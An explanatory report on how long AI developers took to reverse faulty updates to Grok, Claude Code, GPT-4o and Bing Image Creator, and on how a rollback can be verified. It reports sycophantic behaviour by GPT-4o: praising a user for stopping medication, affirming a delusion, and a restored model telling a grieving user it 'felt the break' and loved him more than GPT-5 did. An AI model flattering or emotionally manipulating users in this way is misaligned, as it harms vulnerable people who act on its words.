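Developers took between a few hours and several weeks to reverse a faulty update after recognising the fault. The table groups the reversed updates by layer and measures both intervals from recognition. "Unknown" means that the published dates are not enough to calculate the interval, but the table gives an upper or lower limit where they allow one. The table omits GPT-6 Luna and the goblin habit because OpenAI did not revert either.

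| Case | Layer | Recognition | To first mitigation | To full restoration | Who waited longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Not published |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Hour not published | Unknown | Unknown (about a day at most) | Not published |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that assembles the prompt | Morning of 8 July | More than 3 hours | Unknown | All users of the bot on X |
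| Claude Code, length limit, 2026 | Prompt in client software | By 20 April | Unknown | Unknown (at most 4 days) | Users who had not updated |
| Claude Code, lower effort, 2026 | Setting in client software | By 7 April | Unknown | Unknown (at least 13 days) | Pro and Max subscribers |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | Client software | Not published | Unknown | Unknown (at most 15 days) | Users who had not updated |
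| GPT-5.2, thinking time, 2026 | Setting | Not published | Unknown | Unknown (at most 25 days) | Not published |
| GPT-5 launch, 2025 | Router and choice of models | 8 August | Same day | 4 days for paying users | Free users, who never got GPT-4o back |
| Claude, misrouted requests, 2025 | Serving stack | By 4 September | Unknown | Unknown (at least 14 days) | Amazon Bedrock customers |
| Claude, corrupted output, 2025 | Serving stack | By 28 August | Unknown | Unknown (at least 5 days) | Sonnet 4 users |
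| Claude, token selection, 2025 | Serving stack | By 4 September | Unknown | Unknown (at least 8 days) | Opus 3 users, possibly Sonnet 4 users |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Safety filters | 11 June, by US officials | About 1 day (suspension) | About 20 days | Customers of cloud platforms |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | 27 April | Hours | About 2 days | Paying users |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Weights | By 6 June | Unknown | Unknown | Not published |
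| Bing Image Creator, 2024–25 | Weights of an image model | By about 1 January | Unknown | Unknown (3 to 4 weeks expected) | Users without a subscription |

Both intervals can be computed for only three of the 15 cases, because developers usually publish the date of a fix but not the date they recognised the fault. In the GPT-5.2 case, OpenAI made another small reduction to the Standard thinking time on 3 February 2026 and restored the Extended level the next day, according to its release notes. Staff may have discovered the mistake while working on the Standard setting, in which case detection took more than three weeks and the repair about a day.

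### What sets the speed in each layer

A developer that keeps its system prompt on its own servers can replace it in minutes, so most of the delay comes from finding the harmful wording. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt the same day it recognised the fault. In February 2025, xAI knew which line to remove because users had posted it, and said it "immediately reverted it" (Fortune, 2025). In July, xAI had to disable the bot because it did not know which text was at fault.

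However, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, pointed out that a new prompt may only partly fix the problem because it leaves the weights unchanged.

OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore GPT-4o's earlier weights across ChatGPT. Copying the files probably took little of that time, since a server that reads one gigabyte per second loads a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. If OpenAI had moved its traffic in ten equal rounds, each could have lasted 2.4 hours, leaving most of each round for checking the restored version and balancing the load. This fits OpenAI's explanation that it took a day in order to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

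Anthropic's routing fix of September 2025 took much longer, although it involved no new weights. The company began deploying it on 4 September and finished 12 days later on its own platform and Google Cloud, and 14 days later on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic did not explain the delay, but wrote that any change to its infrastructure requires careful validation across all platforms and configurations. Repairs presumably need the same validation. Bedrock may also have seemed less urgent, since far fewer requests there went to the wrong servers.

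When a fault is in client software, many users can still have it after the developer releases a fix. Anthropic delivered the corrected Claude Code prompt in version 2.1.116, so even this short edit reached users only when they installed that version. If 30 per cent of the remaining users updated each day, about 8 per cent would still have the faulty version after a week.

The people most affected by the lost-reasoning bug may have been among the last to get the fix. The bug occurred in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and people who leave sessions open for days are less likely to restart the program, which keeps running the version it started with until they do. Restarting might have helped even without an update, because according to Anthropic the fault lasted only "for the rest of that process", meaning until the user closed the program.

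### Bing Image Creator's slow rollback

Microsoft's return to an older image model in Bing Image Creator shows how long a rollback of weights can take. The service generates pictures from text using OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On 18 December 2024, Microsoft announced that it was moving from version PR13 of the model to the newer PR16. Users complained that the new pictures looked "plasticky" and cartoonish, and that the service blocked more words.

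On 8 January, Windows Latest's *Bing Image Creator DALL-E 3 PR16* (2025) reported that Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, said the company had reproduced some of the problems and would revert to PR13 until it could fix them. The rollback had begun more than a week earlier and would take another two to three weeks. The old model was already serving all Pro subscribers and about 25 per cent of requests that used boosts, the credits that speed up image creation. Microsoft restored the old model for paying customers first, whereas OpenAI started with free users in its April 2025 rollback.

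Search Engine Land's *Microsoft reverts Bing Image Creator update amid complaints* quotes a version of Ribas's post that calls the deployment process "very slow unfortunately". He did not explain why, but a shortage of machines is one plausible reason. Microsoft had advertised PR16 as twice as fast. If that meant half the machine time per picture, a service that needed 1,000 machines for PR13 would need 500 for PR16. Microsoft might have given the other 500 to another product, and would have had to recover them before everyone could return to PR13.

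Microsoft may instead have moved users slowly out of caution, or because its deployment software was slow. Data Phoenix's *Microsoft reverses changes to Bing Image Creator amid user backlash* reports that some users noticed no gain in speed from PR16, so the saving in machines may have been smaller than Microsoft's figure implies. But the time needed to load the model cannot explain a delay of weeks, because ten rounds spread over four weeks would last nearly three days each, far longer than it takes to load any model.

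Data Phoenix had seen no confirmation that all users had the old model again, so even the total length of this rollback is uncertain.

### Advice that users had already followed

Restoring an earlier model does not help someone who has already acted on the faulty model's advice. In a Reddit screenshot from April 2025, described by Live Science, ChatGPT seemed to praise a user for choosing to stop taking medication. If genuine, the screenshot shows a dangerous answer, but not what the user did afterwards. Nobody has published the rate at which users acted on harmful answers, but if one in a million of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users did, that would be about 500 people.

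Court filings contain more detail about individuals, but mostly concern GPT-4o in general. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines's lawyers allege that the model confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ. They quote an exchange from 28 March 2025, nearly four weeks before the April update. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits in early 2026 involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

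Counts of cases can't isolate the April update's effect either. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so it would appear in many of these cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises the article, cautions that these links do not prove ChatGPT caused any of the events.

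OpenAI has admitted that the April version validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, but the model's part in any particular death or breakdown remains an allegation. Florida's attorney general sued the company on 1 June 2026. The state's lawyers quote OpenAI's April 2025 statement on sycophancy, and according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the behaviour was a designed feature of GPT-4o. OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025 supports the claim that the answers were bad, but in it the company says it did not intend them.

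No published study appears to have measured the lasting effects of the five days in April. OpenAI gave the new version to a small test group before launch, so it could attempt such a study by comparing how often that group and the control group later showed signs of distress. This would capture only the effect of the test group's extra days with the new version, because everyone else received it on 24 and 25 April.

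Better evidence may come from the records that 42 states subpoenaed from OpenAI in June 2026, on subjects that include sycophancy (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). If those records match conversations to model versions, they would make it possible to separate the April update from the versions before and after it.

### Memories, ratings and training data

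The April update also changed when ChatGPT saved memories about its users, according to OpenAI's release notes. If a user described a plan to sell the family home and open a café, for example, the faulty model might call the plan brilliant and save a note that the user was about to start a promising business. After the rollback, the restored model would receive this note as background, with no indication that a sycophantic version wrote it. Sycophantic replies in old conversations can influence the restored model in the same way.

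This effect is plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI acknowledged that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but in its 2 May account it did not mention checking or deleting memories from the days of the faulty update. In May 2026 it introduced "memory sources", which show users some of the saved memories and past chats behind an answer, according to Axios. Users can delete or correct an outdated memory, but they first have to recognise that a flattering one is wrong. A developer could find such memories more reliably by labelling every memory with the model version that wrote it, then rechecking those from a faulty version.

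Anthropic could restore Claude Code's settings and reset subscribers' usage limits, but it could not correct the faulty code that customers had already accepted. A stray Thai character in a program usually causes an error that a programmer notices, but a poor design choice made after too little reasoning may pass every test. Nobody has published an estimate of how much faulty code remains.

User ratings of a faulty model may also remain after the model is rolled back. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to GPT-4o. Training a later model on ratings from 24 to 29 April could reward the same flattery again. OpenAI knows the dates and could exclude those ratings, but it has not said whether it did.

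Excluding the ratings from those five days might achieve little, though. They would make up about 1.4 per cent of a year's ratings if usage is steady, and users can prefer an agreeable answer whichever version wrote it. Changing how ratings influence training would matter more. In its first post after the rollback, OpenAI promised to make that change.

The goblin habit is the best evidence that a fault can spread to later models through an earlier model's answers, because OpenAI found goblin-related words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI has not reported a similar search for flattering answers from April 2025. Such answers would be much harder to find because no single word identifies them.

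### Habits that users had adapted

A rollback can also disrupt people who have adjusted to the faulty version. *The User Adaptation Trap*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes users who add "be critical" to their prompts to counter an overly agreeable model. When the developer restores a balanced model, the same instruction may make it needlessly harsh. The post also claims that people hesitated before sending prompts after the GPT-4o rollback, but it gives no figures or method, so the claim is a hypothesis at best.

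People had only about five days to adapt to the April update. They are more likely to adapt to a fault that lasts longer, such as Claude Code's lower default effort, which some subscribers had for at least 47 days. One user wrote a script to counter Claude Code's instructions to be brief. If Anthropic later removes those instructions, the script could make Claude wordier than he wants.

Some evidence suggests that users become attached to a model's manner over a longer period. According to The Decoder, a Syracuse University researcher analysed posts from the #Keep4o campaign, whose supporters wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, and found clear emotional attachment in about 27 per cent of them. These people had chosen to defend the model, so the percentage does not measure attachment among users in general. The posts also concern GPT-4o as a whole, not the faulty April version.

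A developer can reduce the disruption by announcing the rollback and describing the behaviour that will change. Users then know which workarounds to remove and which to keep.

### Faults in the restored version

The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also sycophantic. Sources disagree about which version it was. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the snapshot of 20 November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a version called GG, from late March 2025. OpenAI described it only as "the previous GPT-4o version". The March version is more likely, because OpenAI had replaced the November one in ChatGPT before the April update. The confusion may have arisen because the November version was the latest dated snapshot available through the API.

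Restoring the November version would have undone any increase in sycophancy from the early 2025 updates, while restoring the March version would have kept it. If the quotations in the Lines complaint are accurate, GPT-4o was already reinforcing a delusion in late March, so rolling back to a version from that time would not have removed the problem.

OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 raises a similar concern. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Austin Gordon's family says that he had become deeply attached to the model and stopped using ChatGPT for several days after GPT-5 replaced it. When GPT-4o returned, he told it that he felt as though he had "lost something". According to transcripts in the lawsuit, it answered that it had also "felt the break" and that GPT-5 did not love him the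 way GPT-4o did. Gordon later killed himself. The transcripts are evidence of what the restored model wrote, but the claim that its return contributed to his death remains an allegation.

The measured improvements since then come from newer models. Digital Trends mentions a study in which researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI could not have achieved these gains by rolling back GPT-4o, because the earlier versions it still had were not trained for them.

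### How a developer can show that a rollback is complete

To convince outsiders that a rollback worked, a developer needs to show that every user has the earlier version again and that the fault is gone. After the April rollback, OpenAI published the dates and said that all GPT-4o traffic was using the previous version. Altman also reported the rollback's progress for free and paying users. But the company did not give the restored version's identifier or compare how sycophantic the two versions were. Its release process did not include a sycophancy test at the time, but OpenAI could have tested both versions afterwards.

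Anthropic's account of the 2025 serving faults is more detailed. It gives dates for the affected models and platforms, and includes code extracts and a short program that reproduced the compiler bug. These details are good evidence of what caused the faults, but not that the repair worked. Anthropic published no quality scores from before, during and after the faults, although its new evaluations could have produced them.

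In 2026 Anthropic also gave the number of the Claude Code version that contained each fix, so users could compare it with the version on their own computers. Readers could check the company's statements against its public release notes, which show that high effort returned late for Pro and Max subscribers.

xAI published Grok's new system prompt after the July 2025 fault, as Engadget reported, and said it had replayed the threads that produced the hateful replies. It did not publish the results. The prompt was also weak proof that the old instructions were gone, because they had never appeared in the public copy. Microsoft gave the most useful progress report during a rollback, with Ribas's figure of 25 per cent of boosted requests.

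Outside researchers can test some of these claims. Chauvin and colleagues can use a model's log probabilities to detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues' method detected all 155 model substitutions they tested and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. Even for GPT-6 Astra, a check costs about $0.67. But either method can verify a rollback only if a researcher measured the old version before the faulty one replaced it. Both also work through an API, whereas OpenAI released the April update in the ChatGPT app.

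*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a third method, which compares a service with a trusted copy of the model that the tester controls. This works for open-weight models, but outsiders have no such copy of GPT-4o or Claude.

Even a well-prepared test can mistake a genuine rollback for a failed one. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that existing methods compare a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, so a legitimate change to the system prompt or sampling settings can make the same model look like a different one. If OpenAI kept its new system prompt after restoring GPT-4o's weights, the answers might not have matched measurements from before 24 April. A match would therefore be stronger evidence that a rollback succeeded than a mismatch would be that it failed, and the developer should publish any settings it has not restored.

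A match from one account also doesn't show that the rollback reached every user. If a researcher sends 3,000 requests from one account, all of them may reach machines that already run the restored version, while another subscription plan or cloud platform still has the faulty one. The researcher would need accounts on several plans and platforms, and the developer could help by publishing the share of traffic on each that it has moved to the restored version.

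For closed models, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret verification material and use it to check the reasoning summaries that a service shows its users. The auditor would not need to see the weights during the check. The method would not have helped with GPT-4o, which does not produce reasoning summaries, and the developer would have to set it up before anything went wrong.

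A simpler option is to give researchers temporary access to the faulty and restored versions under separate identifiers. They could send the same hundred bad business plans to both and count how often each approved them. This would need only a few copies of each model, and OpenAI could have arranged it in May 2025 without returning ordinary users to the faulty update. If the fault was a security weakness, the developer could limit access to vetted researchers.
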